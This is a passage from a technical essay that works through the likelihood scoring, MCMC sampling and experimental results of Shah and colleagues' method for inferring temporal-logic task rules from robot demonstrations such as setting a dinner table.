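The bracketed term is the largest number of clauses that a formula for the task can have: one for each candidate "always" condition, one for each subtask and one for the order of each pair of subtasks. This is 3 for the fork and spoon (which have no "always" conditions) and 37 for the dinner table. Shah and colleagues chose the setting so that one violation cancels the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations.

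If ε is the number that goes into the ratio above, it has the opposite effect. For the fork and spoon, ε is 4 × 0.693 × 3, or about 8.3. The longest possible formula scores only 8 when a demonstration satisfies it, so every formula would score higher on a demonstration that violates it. Suppose one person puts the fork down first and another puts the spoon down first, and both orders are acceptable. "No order" fits both demonstrations and scores 4 × 4 = 16. "Fork before spoon" fits only one but scores higher, at 8 × 8.3, or about 66.

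The setting of ε makes sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the score. Each demonstration that satisfies the longest formula, which has N_max clauses, multiplies that formula's score by 2^N_max. Four of them therefore add 4 × log 2 × N_max to the natural logarithm of the score, which is exactly ε. Subtracting ε from the log score, which is the same as multiplying the score by e^(−ε), cancels the effect of those four demonstrations. A violation then has a weight of 2^(−4 N_max). For the fork and spoon this is 1/4,096, and "fork before spoon" scores 8/4,096, or about 0.002, against 16 for "no order".

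| | Fork and spoon | Dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of clauses | 3 | 37 |
| Weight for the longest formula when satisfied | 8 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Weight for a violation, ε as a plain factor | 8.3 | 103 |
| Weight for a violation, ε as a log penalty | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

None of the papers states that ε is a logarithm, but several things besides the stated aim support this inference. The complexity-independent rule needs ε to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise 1 − ε is negative. On their conference poster, Shah and colleagues describe the corresponding ratio of satisfied to violated as "a large number". Sobti and colleagues write of "some small ϵ". WebPPL, the programming language Shah and colleagues used, takes scores of this kind as logarithms. The 2023 article works through the same case of two subtasks done once in each order, and concludes that the learner would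 very likely reject the ordered formula in favour of the unordered one. If ε were a plain factor, the learner would instead favour the ordered formula.

Even so, ε still appears as a plain divisor in the papers, including *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), which also adds a likelihood for executions that a teacher rejects. There seems to be no public code from the 2018 experiments to settle the question. The plain reading is also less obviously wrong in the dinner-table task, because a violation would score higher than satisfaction only for formulas with six or fewer clauses, and the true rule has twelve.

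### How much one mistake costs

One violation cancels four good demonstrations only for the longest possible formula, and only in comparison with the empty formula, whose score never changes. The log penalty is much harsher for shorter formulas. The twelve-clause dinner-table rule, for example, gains a factor of 2¹² from each good demonstration and loses a factor of 2¹⁴⁸ from each bad one, so it takes more than twelve good demonstrations to make up for a single violation.

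A faulty demonstration counts even more heavily against the true rule when the rival formula is close to it. If one demonstrator forgets the fork, the demonstration still satisfies a rival that is identical to the true rule except that it lacks the fork clause. That demonstration favours the rival by 2¹⁵⁹ to 1 (2¹¹ for the eleven clauses that hold, against 2⁻¹⁴⁸ for the violation). The prior favours the true rule by 4 to 1, because each subtask is included with probability 0.8, and each complete demonstration favours it by 2 to 1. It would therefore take 157 complete demonstrations to make the two formulas equally probable, whereas three would be enough if ε were a plain factor.

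In the fork-and-spoon example, five fork-first demonstrations raise the probability of the ordering rule to 0.97, and a single spoon-first demonstration then drops it to about 0.002. This drop is correct if the order was only a habit and never mattered, but wrong if the sixth person made a mistake. Offsetting each such mistake would take fourteen fork-first demonstrations.

The complexity-independent scoring rule handles faulty demonstrations less well in the long run. Once a single demonstration violates the true formula, a looser rival that fits every demonstration stays ahead permanently, because good demonstrations give both formulas the same likelihood.

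Neither likelihood depends on how badly a demonstration violates a formula. A demonstration that omits one fork and one that leaves the whole table bare both violate the twelve-clause formula, and both lower its score by the same amount. The learner can still distinguish these demonstrations to some extent through other candidates, because the first satisfies many partial formulas that the second does not.

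### Clauses are not fair coins

The weight 2^N assumes that each clause independently has an even chance of holding by luck, but ordering clauses are not independent. Three stacked pieces have three ordering clauses and so eight truth patterns. Two of these are impossible because they are circular, such as plate before small plate, small plate before bowl and bowl before plate. The other six correspond to the six possible orders of the pieces. In general, a fixed sequence of n subtasks has n(n − 1)/2 ordering clauses and so 2^(n(n − 1)/2) truth patterns, of which n! can occur. If a person without a rule is equally likely to choose any order, the correct weight for a demonstration that follows the sequence is n!.

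| Subtasks in a fixed sequence | Ordering clauses | Credit from counting clauses | Correct credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 |

The excess is small for the true dinner-table ordering, which gets a credit of 8 instead of the correct 6. Under the forest prior, having no ordering starts out 450 times as probable as the true ordering. The true ordering becomes more probable after three demonstrations, whereas with the correct credit it would take four.

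For long sequences the excess is enormous, and it compounds with every demonstration. It also makes habits look more like rules. Under the forest prior, the seven clauses that express "fork first" receive a credit of 128 per demonstration, when the correct credit is 8. Three demonstrations by people who happen to start with the fork then count as evidence of about two million to one, instead of 512 to 1. One contrary demonstration is still enough to overturn the rule, so the overcounting does the most harm when nobody happens to vary the order.

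"Always" and "eventually" clauses have a different problem, because some are much harder to satisfy by accident than others. Suppose a person moving at random would keep clear of the centrepiece nine times in ten but leave a fork on its marked spot only once in a thousand. *G clear* should then get a factor of about 1.1 and *F fork* a factor of 1,000, but both get a factor of 2.

A clause also contributes its factor of 2 when its condition is false. A demonstration with no dessert on the menu provides no evidence about the dessert-spoon rule but still doubles the weight of any formula containing it. For a task with several menus, the learner could assign a rule high probability before seeing any demonstration to which it applied.

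Because the score depends on the number of clauses, two formulas with the same meaning can also have different scores. In the dinner-table rule, the two redundant clauses about the dinner plate and the small plate multiply the weight by 4 for each demonstration, or by about a million after ten demonstrations. The learner therefore tends to choose the longest way of writing a rule.

That is mostly harmless when someone only wants to know which executions are acceptable. It even helps in the 2018 tests, where Shah and colleagues score an inferred formula by the clauses it shares with the true one. They wrote the true dinner-table rule in its long form, so the equivalent ten-clause version would score only 10/12, or 0.83. But it affects comparisons between formulas that differ in meaning. "*F spoon*, and no spoon until the fork" requires the fork and then the spoon, while "*F fork* and *F spoon*"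 requires both in any order. Each has two clauses, so a demonstration that places the fork before the spoon gives them equal weight, although the first formula is stricter.

### The link to maximum entropy

Shah and colleagues present the clause count as a substitute for the true probability of a demonstration, which they could not know because it depends on the dynamics of the domain and on the people demonstrating. They wanted a score that needs no knowledge of either and works unchanged across tasks. In 2023 they connected it to earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) derives a likelihood from the principle of maximum entropy, using the distribution over traces that matches the teacher's success rate and assumes least about everything else. If the teacher satisfies a rule with probability s, and someone acting at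 random would satisfy it with probability r, a satisfying demonstration has weight s/r and a violating one (1 − s)/(1 − r). For a near-perfect teacher, s is close to 1. If random behavior satisfies each of the N clauses independently with probability 1/2, then r = 2^(−N), and a satisfying demonstration has a weight of about 2^N.

The match therefore depends on the coin assumption, which the maximum-entropy rule does not need. A robot with a simulator could estimate r directly by acting at random many times. For a sequence of five pieces placed in random order, the estimate would be close to the correct value, 1/120. A redundant clause or one whose condition was false would leave r unchanged, so neither would add to the formula's score. This method requires a simulator, and a great many runs for a strict rule that random behaviour almost never satisfies.

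The maximum-entropy rule also needs no separate ε, because the penalty for a violation follows from how often the teacher makes mistakes. If the 2018 setting for the dinner table is read as a log penalty, it implies a teacher who makes a mistake about once in 4 × 10⁴⁴ demonstrations. With a more realistic error rate of one in a hundred, and the same coin assumption for r, the true rule would need 16 complete demonstrations, instead of 157, to recover from the forgotten fork. Shah and colleagues could have set the penalty this way and kept their clause count.

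Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, explain that the 2017 maximum entropy model is valid only if actions have predictable results or the teacher fixes every action in advance. Otherwise the model lets the teacher's choices depend on events that have not happened yet. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, and a wind sometimes blows it off course. The 2017 model would discount the chance of being blown aside, so it would not predict that the agent corrects its path afterwards. Similarly, it would not predict that someone straightens a plate after it slides.

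Their replacement uses causal entropy, in which each action may depend only on what has happened so far. It uses the teacher's actions as well as the results, so a failed attempt can count in favour of a rule if the actions show what the teacher was trying to do. The 2018 likelihoods use only the trace of propositions, and under them a failed attempt at a rule always counts against it.

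## 2018: drawing formulas from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bayes' rule computes the posterior by dividing the product of prior and likelihood by a sum over every candidate formula, and for many real tasks that sum has too many terms to compute. The dinner-table task has about 200 million candidates under the sets-of-chains prior, so a program that scored a million formulas a second could compute the exact posterior in under four minutes. A task with twelve subtasks has about 10¹⁴ candidates, and the same program would take about three years.

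WebPPL, the probabilistic programming language that Shah and colleagues used, has an exact method called enumeration, which runs a program once for each possible sequence of random choices. This is slower still, because many shuffles of the subtasks lead to the same formula. The dinner table would need at least 2.6 billion runs. WebPPL's documentation describes the exact calculation as intractable in general and offers several approximations. Shah and colleagues chose Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves at random from formula to formula and estimates each formula's probability from its share of the visits.

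### The acceptance rule

The kind of MCMC they used is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Start with some formula φ.
2. Propose another formula φ′, with probability q(φ′ | φ).
3. Move to φ′ with probability a(φ → φ′). Otherwise stay at φ.
4. Add one to the count for the current formula, whether or not it has changed, and go back to step 2.

The acceptance probability a has to make the long-run share of visits to each formula equal its posterior probability. It is enough for the traffic between every pair of formulas to balance:

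P(φ | D) · q(φ′ | φ) · a(φ → φ′) = P(φ′ | D) · q(φ | φ′) · a(φ′ → φ)

If proposals alone would send more traffic one way than the other, the algorithm accepts every move in the quieter direction and only a fraction in the busier one. That gives

a(φ → φ′) = min(1, [P(φ′) · P(D | φ′) · q(φ | φ′)] / [P(φ) · P(D | φ) · q(φ′ | φ)])

The sum over all formulas cancels because it divides both posteriors. The q terms correct for uneven proposals. Without them, the chain would visit frequently proposed formulas too often. The original 1953 algorithm required proposals to be equally likely in both directions, and Hastings removed that restriction in 1970 (*Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference*, 2016).

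Now suppose that each proposal is a fresh draw from the prior, so that q(φ′ | φ) = P(φ′) and q(φ | φ′) = P(φ). The product P(φ) · P(φ′) then appears above and below the line, and only the likelihoods remain:

a(φ → φ′) = min(1, P(D | φ′) / P(D | φ))

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) gives the same result for proposals of this kind. The prior still affects the answer because it determines how often each formula is proposed.

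In their 2023 article, Shah and colleagues work through an example with two subtasks. They draw proposals from the prior but also include the prior in the acceptance ratio, P(φ₂) · P(D | φ₂) over P(φ₁) · P(D | φ₁). That ratio is correct only when proposals are equally likely in both directions. Here it counts the prior twice, so in the long run the chain would visit formulas in proportion to P(φ)² · P(D | φ). Under the forest prior, the true dinner-table ordering would then need six demonstrations, instead of three, to become more probable than no ordering. The experiments probably avoided this error, because WebPPL computes the acceptance ratio itself.

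### Three steps by hand

In the earlier example of the fork and the spoon, suppose both pieces are known to be necessary and one demonstration places the fork first. The sets-of-chains prior gives 0.35 to "fork before spoon", 0.30 to "no order" and 0.35 to "spoon before fork". If ε is read as a log penalty, their likelihood weights are 8, 4 and 1/4,096, respectively. The sampler starts at "no order" and draws proposals from the prior. It accepts a proposal if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the ratio of its likelihood to that of the current formula.

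| Step | Current formula | Proposal | Likelihood ratio | Random number | Formula counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No order | Spoon before fork | 1/16,384 | 0.42 | No order |
| 2 | No order | Fork before spoon | 2 | 0.65 | Fork before spoon |
| 3 | Fork before spoon | No order | 0.5 | 0.73 | Fork before spoon |

Three steps are far too few for an estimate, but the long-run shares are easy to calculate. From "no order", the sampler moves to "fork before spoon" on 35% of steps, since it accepts every such proposal. From "fork before spoon", it draws "no order" from the prior on 30% of steps and accepts half of those proposals, so it moves on 15% of steps. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent when "fork before spoon" has 70% of the visits and "no order" has 30%, which matches the exact posterior of 0.70.

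Step 3 counts "fork before spoon" a second time because the sampler rejected the proposal and stayed there. The 2023 article says instead that the frequency of the *accepted* samples gives the posterior. Taken literally, that would leave out the repeats and put "fork before spoon" at 0.64. This also looks like a mistake in the explanation only. WebPPL sampler code posted by the GitHub user stuhlmueller (2015) adds the current value to the tally whether or not the last proposal was accepted.

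### How WebPPL changes a formula

By default, according to the *Methods* page of its documentation, WebPPL uses "single site" Metropolis-Hastings, which changes one random choice at each step instead of drawing a whole new formula. For the dinner table under the sets-of-chains prior, the choices are the nine coin flips, the shuffle and the seven decisions about where to break the chains. The sampler picks one at random, draws it again, and reuses the old values of the others. The new set of choices produces the proposed formula.

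To reuse old values, the sampler has to match each choice in a new run of the program to the same choice in the previous run. Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011) did this in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation* by naming each choice after its position in the program's execution and storing its value under that name. The technique works on ordinary programs, so Shah and colleagues could write their priors as short programs and leave the sampling to WebPPL.

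By default, the new value comes from the distribution that the program specifies, so its prior probability cancels just as it did for whole formulas. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* adds two corrections. The first is the number of choices in the old run divided by the number in the new run, because the chance of picking any particular choice depends on how many there are. The second accounts for reused values whose probabilities have changed. These corrections don't matter when the sampler redraws a gap in the sets-of-chains program, but they do in the forest program, where one choice can change the number of later choices and their probabilities.

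The sampler sometimes needs extra steps to make a small change to a formula. In the fork-and-spoon example, "no order" can come from a shuffle with either piece first, followed by a break. If the fork is first, redrawing the break can give "fork before spoon" immediately. If the spoon is first, the same change gives "spoon before fork", which the sampler will almost certainly reject, so it has to redraw the shuffle to put the fork first.

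Whole-formula proposals avoid such detours but rarely produce a good formula in a larger task. *Effect Handlers for Programmable Inference* (2023) explains that their acceptance rate falls as the number of random choices grows, because all the choices have to be good at once. The prior produces the exact twelve-clause dinner-table rule about once in 350,000 draws, so 10,000 independent draws would have a 3% chance of including it. Changing one choice at a time lets the sampler keep the clauses that already fit and improve the rest.

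WebPPL's *Drift Kernels* warns that drawing new values from the prior can still waste many proposals when the posterior is concentrated where the prior probability is low. It suggests proposing values close to the current one. For a shuffle, that could mean swapping two neighbouring subtasks. Shah and colleagues do not mention using such proposals.

### Settings, output and running time

Shah and colleagues took 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100 as burn-in, because early samples may still reflect the arbitrary starting formula. They stored the result as a table of distinct formulas with their frequencies. With one fork-first demonstration, such a table would show about 7,000 visits to "fork before spoon", about 3,000 to "no order", and most likely none to "spoon before fork". The most frequent formula is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula, the one with the highest posterior probability.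 A robot can use it as its best guess or keep the whole table as a record of its uncertainty.

In simulated tasks where an agent visits points on a map, the method took an average of 10 minutes on a desktop computer with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. Both work out to about a hundredth of a second per demonstration per proposal. Shah and colleagues say the time also depends on the length of the demonstrations, which suggests that the program went through them again for every proposal.

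Much of that work looks avoidable, because whether a clause holds on a given demonstration never changes. The dinner table has only 65 possible clauses, counting both directions of each ordering, so a program could check each clause once per demonstration and then look up the answers. Ritchie, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) developed a more general form of this idea in *C3*, which stores the results of function calls and reuses them when their inputs have not changed. It cut the time per proposal by a factor of 20 to 100 on several common models, and WebPPL includes it as an optional method.

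For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, the breadth-first miner of signal temporal logic formulas. With a limit of three clauses, it took 33 minutes, and the formulas it found captured none of the "always", "eventually" or ordering behaviour in the tasks. With five or ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours. The comparison favours the sampler somewhat, because TempLogIn also has to find the numerical thresholds that define its propositions, while Shah and colleagues supplied the sampler's thresholds in advance. But the number of formulas in TempLogIn's search grows exponentially with the number of clauses, and TempLogIn must evaluate every candidate of one length before moving to the next.

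Under the sets-of-chains prior, a first draw for the dinner-table task has between 18 and 19 clauses on average, more than the true rule. The sampler can also add or remove several clauses in one step by joining or splitting chains. It therefore does not have to work up from short formulas, although a NeurIPS reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper thought it did.

Shah and colleagues list fixed running times as an advantage of MCMC, since the user decides how many proposals to make. But a harder task may need many more proposals to reach the same accuracy, which is a better reason to worry about scaling than the one the reviewer gave.

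### Whether 10,000 samples are enough

Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2023 article reports acceptance rates, which WebPPL can print, or a convergence check, which tests whether the visit frequencies have settled close to the posterior. On their conference poster, Shah and colleagues describe the complexity-based posterior as more confident than the complexity-independent one. The 2018 paper reports that its output contained fewer distinct formulas as demonstrations were added, but a stuck sampler would also return few distinct formulas.

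In *Introduction to MCMC*, Geyer calls this danger pseudo-convergence. If a sampler takes a very long time to move between regions, its output can look settled when it has explored only the region where it began. He writes that some of the most alarming cases occur when the states are discrete, as formulas are.

Suppose a task has four pieces, and everyone places the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. Half of the demonstrators put the fork down first of all, and the other half put it down just before the bowl. The fork therefore always precedes the bowl, but under the sets-of-chains prior the bowl can belong to only one chain. Two orderings fit all the demonstrations:

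- dinner plate, small plate, bowl in one chain and the fork on its own (three clauses)
- dinner plate, small plate in one chain and fork, bowl in another (two clauses)

The prior gives the two-clause and three-clause orderings equal probability, and each demonstration favours the three-clause ordering by 2 to 1. After 20 demonstrations, it is ahead by a million to one. But no single change of a random choice leads from the two-clause ordering to the three-clause one. The sampler first has to drop a clause that fits or accept one that half of the demonstrations violate, which becomes less likely as demonstrations are added. After five demonstrations, it accepts the loss of a clause with probability 1/32, so it soon leaves the two-clause ordering. After 20, the probability is about one in a million, and a sampler that had reached the two-clause ordering would probably spend the rest of its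 10,000 samples there. Its output would then put nearly all the probability on the wrong formula.

One published result may be an example of this. In a simulated task where the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the full order from a large training set, while the forest prior failed even with 30 demonstrations. The forest prior cannot explain the failure. With the published settings, it makes the closest alternative formula, which leaves the last two points unordered, 10 times as probable as the full order. Each demonstration doubles the odds in favour of the full order, so after 30 demonstrations it should be about a hundred million times as probable as the alternative. If the code matched the published description, the sampler probably never reached the formula that held almost all of the posterior probability.

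A standard precaution is to run several chains from different starting points and compare the variation between them with the variation within each, an approach that Brooks and Gelman generalised. For formulas, one could compare the number of clauses. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the experiments showed only one run, and asked for repetitions because different people would demonstrate a task differently. Repeated runs on the same demonstrations would also have tested the sampler. Geyer cautions that agreement between runs is reassuring only if at least one of them starts in each region where a chain could get stuck. Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs on the four-piece task ended at different orderings, one could use the orderings' priors and likelihoods to see which scored higher.

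## 2018: tests on simulated routes and a dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated routes across a map and on setting a dinner table. They wrote the rules for both, so they could compare every formula the sampler returned with the true one.

### Counting shared clauses

The similarity score is the number of clauses that the inferred formula shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. With C and C* for the two sets of clauses,

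L(φ) = |C ∩ C*| / |C ∪ C*|

This ratio is the Jaccard index. It equals 1 when the two formulas have the same clauses and 0 when they have none in common. The table below gives the index for seven formulas, each compared with the twelve-clause dinner-table rule. The last column is for a meal that needs all eight pieces, which people can place in 6,720 acceptable orders.

| Inferred formula | Shared | In either | Score | What it gets wrong |
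|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| True rule plus "fork before spoon" | 12 | 13 | 0.92 | Rejects half the acceptable orders |
| True rule without *G clear* | 11 | 12 | 0.92 | Lets people knock the centrepiece |
| True rule with small plate and bowl swapped | 11 | 13 | 0.85 | Rejects every acceptable order |
| Ten-clause version of the true rule | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | Nothing |
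| True rule without its ordering clauses | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | Accepts all 40,320 orders, five sixths of them wrong |
| One complete, acceptable order | 12 | 37 | 0.32 | Rejects all but one acceptable order |

The score depends only on how many clauses differ, whatever their effect. An extra rule about cutlery lowers the score by 0.08, and so does a missing safety rule. The formula with two stacked pieces swapped, which no correct execution can satisfy, scores higher than the ten-clause formula that means the same as the true rule.

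A score of 0.75 is also easy to get. A formula only needs to include every condition and subtask on the user's lists, without any ordering, and the prior already favours including everything. The headline result of "over 90% similarity" should therefore be compared with a baseline of 0.75, since the learner has little to discover in the dinner-table rule beyond its three ordering clauses.

Shah and colleagues summarise each posterior by its expected similarity, which is the average score of the formulas weighted by their probabilities, and by the best score among the five most probable formulas. The second measure is generous, because only someone who already knows the true rule can pick out the best of the five, and the fifth formula has a probability of at most 0.2. They also count the inferred orderings as correct, incorrect (the reverse of a true one) or extra.

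### Routes past points and threats

In the simulated tasks, an agent crosses a flat map, where it must visit certain points and avoid threats. The points stay fixed, but five threats appear in random places for each demonstration. A point inside a threat's zone counts as inaccessible, so its condition proposition is false and the agent may skip it.

A program generated the routes from the true rule, so every demonstration followed it. The tests show how well the learner chooses among formulas that fit the evidence, but not whether it can handle demonstrations that contain mistakes.

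There were three scenarios, the third of which first appeared in the 2021 preprint of the journal article by Shah and colleagues. The clause counts below assume that the agent had to avoid all five threats. The "no ordering" column gives the score of a formula with every clause except the orderings.

| Scenario | Required order | Clauses in true rule | Score with no ordering | Sets of chains | Forests |
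|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four points in a fixed sequence | 15 | 0.60 | Exact rule with a larger training set | Exact rule not found with 30 demonstrations |
| 2 | Three of five points in sequence | 13 | 0.77 | True rule in the top five from 10 demonstrations | Same |
| 3 | None among five points | 10 | 1.00 | True rule most probable from 10 demonstrations | Same |

On their conference poster, Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% in the first two scenarios with more than 10 demonstrations. The poster lists five points for Scenario 1, but both papers describe four.

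Shah and colleagues compared their complexity-based and complexity-independent likelihoods in Scenario 1, using the prior that allows only a single chain. The complexity-based likelihood came closer to the full specification. The number of distinct formulas in its output also fell as demonstrations were added, which did not happen with the complexity-independent likelihood.

This comparison is a weaker test than it seems. Under the single-chain prior, every candidate puts the four points in a complete order, which takes six ordering clauses. One demonstration that visits all four points rules out 23 of the 24 possible orders under either scoring rule. The only remaining uncertainty is which of the five "always" and four "eventually" clauses belong in the rule. No demonstration violates any of these nine clauses, and there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to include or omit them.

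Given the published settings, each of the nine clauses should keep its prior probability of 0.8 under the complexity-independent rule, however many demonstrations are added. Under the complexity-based rule, each demonstration should double the odds that a clause belongs to the formula.

| Scoring rule | Demonstrations | Probability of the complete formula | Distinct formulas in 10,000 independent draws |
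|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity-independent | 5 | 0.13 | About 370 |
| Complexity-independent | 10 | 0.13 | About 370 |
| Complexity-based | 5 | 0.93 | About 26 |
| Complexity-based | 10 | 0.998 | About 9 |

A Markov chain's draws are correlated, so it would find somewhat fewer formulas than this, but the pattern matches the reported one. With a coin that comes up "include" four times in five, the complete formula has the highest prior probability. Both scoring rules should therefore have ranked the true formula first, and the size principle should have changed only the learner's confidence in it. This qualifies Shah and colleagues' explanation that the complexity-independent rule favoured simple, uninformative formulas with high prior probability.

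Scenario 1 is also an easy test for a rule that favors longer formulas. If the agent has to avoid every threat, the true formula contains every possible clause for the task, so the learner cannot add an unnecessary one.

Shah and colleagues then ran Scenario 1 with the two flexible priors, sets of chains and forests, both under the complexity-based rule. Forests came closer to the true task rule when there were few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, only sets of chains recovered the exact task rule, and the forest prior itself cannot explain why forests did not.

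The forests' early lead is also puzzling, because sets of chains should have been ahead from the start. The true rule has six ordering clauses. With four points and the published settings, the average before any demonstration is 0.9 under forests and 3.4 under sets of chains. Shah and colleagues attribute the forests' lead to a preference for longer chains, but these averages don't fit that explanation.

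Scenario 2 is the most informative of the three because the learner has to find some orderings and reject others. The agent visits points 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and points 2 and 4 at any time. If it chooses at random among the permitted orders, point 1 comes before point 2 three times in four, so this accidental ordering holds in all ten demonstrations with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. The same is true of points 1 and 4. A forest can add either ordering to the true rule without changing the rest. A set of chains would have to fix point 2's place in the whole sequence, which ten random routes would almost certainly contradict. Forests should therefore learn an extra ordering from about one in nine training sets of ten routes, and more often when threats make some points inaccessible.

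Scenario 3 requires no order, so ten random routes contradict nearly every possible ordering. From ten routes on, the true rule ranked first under both priors, although the forest posterior still contained more surplus orderings. The true rule here includes everything on the lists, so a learner that followed the coin flips and ignored the demonstrations would also have found it.

### Seventy-one table settings

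For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues recorded six people setting out the eight pieces while keeping clear of the centrepiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and each person's wrists. The pieces varied with the menu, but each piece always went in the same place, which was marked on the table.

The participants gave 71 demonstrations, about twelve each. The number of table configurations is four in the poster, but in the 2023 article Shah and colleagues mention eight in one sentence and four in the next. The learner trained on random subsets of the demonstrations, ranging from about 30 to all 71, with the sets-of-chains prior and with the forest prior.

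The experimenters determined the true rule. They chose which pieces each menu needed and where the pieces went, which accounts for the eight "eventually" clauses, and they told participants to avoid the centrepiece. The three ordering clauses come from configurations in which the bowl sat on the small plate and the small plate on the dinner plate. These pieces had to be placed from the bottom up, because a plate can't go under pieces already in place unless someone lifts them again.

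Agreement with this rule shows that the learner can recover constraints that the set-up and the objects imposed on people's behaviour. This is useful because a robot doing the same job faces the same constraints. But no one asked the participants what rules they thought they were following, so the study does not show whether the inferred formulas match rules that people would state.

With the sets-of-chains prior, the true rule was among the five most probable formulas for every training set. The claim in the 2018 paper is stronger, "correctly identified the ground truth in all cases", and the top-five qualification comes from the journal version. With the forest prior, the inferred formulas contained extra orderings. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its MAP formula had one extra clause, which required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues went back to the recordings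 and found that four demonstrations violated this clause.

The habit behind this clause may be weaker than 67 out of 71 suggests. Some of the 67 may satisfy "fork before spoon" automatically because the menu needed no fork or no spoon. The demonstrations also came from only six people. If each person had picked one acceptable order at random and always kept to it, all six would agree about the fork and the spoon with probability 1/32. Across the 25 pairs of pieces that the true rule leaves free, they would agree by chance on a little over two on average. The learner gets no more information about a person's fixed routine from twelve demonstrations than from one, but the likelihood counts all twelve.

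### Does "fork before spoon" win on the published numbers?

One demonstration that contradicts an accidental ordering should be enough to keep that ordering out of the MAP formula, and there were four such demonstrations. Readers can check the result using the published settings, assuming all 71 demonstrations satisfy the true rule.

Each demonstration that satisfies a formula multiplies the formula's score by 2^N, where N is the number of clauses. The true rule has 12 clauses and gains 12 powers of two from each of 71 demonstrations. The longer formula has 13 clauses and gains 13 from each of 67. The effect of the other four, which violate the longer formula, depends on the violation penalty, ε. The papers print ε as a plain divisor, but it makes more sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the score. As a log penalty, it lowers the score by 148 powers of two per violation, whereas as a plain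 factor it is about 103 and raises the score by 6.7.

| Powers of two | True rule | True rule plus "fork before spoon" |
|---|---|---|
| From satisfying demonstrations | 71 × 12 = 852 | 67 × 13 = 871 |
| From four violations, ε as a log penalty | 0 | −592 |
| **Total with ε as a log penalty** | **852** | **279** |
| From four violations, ε as a plain factor | 0 | 27 |
| **Total with ε as a plain factor** | **852** | **898** |

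Under the log penalty, the likelihood of the true rule is 2⁵⁷³ times that of the formula with the surplus rule. Under the plain reading, the formula with the surplus rule has the higher likelihood, by a factor of 2⁴⁶. The forest prior favors the true rule by a factor of ten, which is too small to change either result. Only one of the two readings can therefore yield the MAP formula that Shah and colleagues report.

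So perhaps the code used ε as a plain factor. The two versions could differ only in what the program passes to WebPPL's *factor* function. This function adds its argument to the log probability of the current run, so passing −ε applies the log penalty and passing log ε applies the plain factor. With the plain factor, the learner would add any single ordering that held in at least 61 of the 71 demonstrations.

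However, this explanation conflicts with the other dinner-table result. Sets of chains can also express "fork before spoon", and under that prior the plain reading would favor the longer formula by a factor of about 2^44, or more than ten trillion to one. A sampler taking 10,000 samples would then have almost no chance of visiting the true rule, let alone ranking it in the top five. The log penalty is consistent with the result under sets of chains but not with the result under forests.

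The sampler may not have converged, which could explain the difference between the two priors. To find the improvement, it had only to move the spoon out from under the fork, but the printed forest program makes that move difficult. A number assigns each piece to a tree, and the sampler keeps the other pieces' numbers when it changes one. If the spoon starts a new tree, the next piece that used to start its own tree now has the same number as the spoon and goes beneath it. The demonstrations contradict this ordering, so the sampler rejects the whole change. Unless the spoon came late in the shuffle, it could stay under the fork for a very long time.

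The assumption about the 71 demonstrations could also be wrong. A demonstration would violate the true rule if a piece came to rest just outside its tolerance or a wrist strayed too near the centrepiece. If this happened in the same four demonstrations, the surplus clause would bring no penalty and would gain a factor of 2^67. But a formula without the violated clause would do much better, and the MAP formula had no clause missing. Alternatively, the four exceptions may have been visible in the recordings but not in the traces that the learner received. The longer formula would then lead by a factor of 2^71, but it should also have led under sets of chains.

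Without the code or the traces, we can't tell from the published results which of these happened. A simpler learner that keeps a clause unless a demonstration breaks it would have avoided the error, because it would have dropped "fork before spoon" at the first exception. Shah and colleagues did not include such a baseline for the dinner table. It would have shown how much the posterior adds with 71 almost faultless demonstrations.

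### The true rule in fourth place

*Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) used one of these posteriors, inferred from 30 table-setting demonstrations, to control a robot arm. That training set was chosen because it left the most uncertainty. The posterior contained 25 formulas and had an expected similarity of 85%. The true rule was only the fourth most probable, so its probability was at most a quarter, but such a result counts as a full success on the top-five measure.

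The most probable formula lacked an ordering that the true rule contains. To plan with a formula, the robot's software converts it into a diagram whose states record how much of the task remains, and this formula produced 193 states. Six unordered pieces can each be placed or not, which gives 64 combinations. A pair with a required order has three acceptable stages (neither placed, only the first placed, both placed), which brings the total to 192, and one more state represents failure. The formula therefore required all eight pieces but ordered only one pair, so it was at least two clauses short of the true rule.

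That ranking is hard to get from the published likelihood. If all 30 demonstrations satisfied the true rule, its two additional clauses should have made its likelihood higher than the looser formula's by a factor of 2^60, or about a billion billion. The looser formula has a higher prior probability, but only by a factor of 3 under sets of chains and 45 under forests. The reading of ε makes no difference here, because no demonstration violates either formula.

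Faulty demonstrations do not easily explain it either. With the log penalty, a single violation would put the true rule behind by a factor of about 2^100, so it would not appear in the output at all, let alone come fourth. With the plain factor, about eleven of the 30 demonstrations would have to violate the true rule for the two formulas to be equally probable. The sampler may not have converged, or the code may have given each clause less weight than the printed formula does. In either case, the output frequencies would be a poor guide to the posterior probabilities under the published model.

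### When surplus orderings do harm

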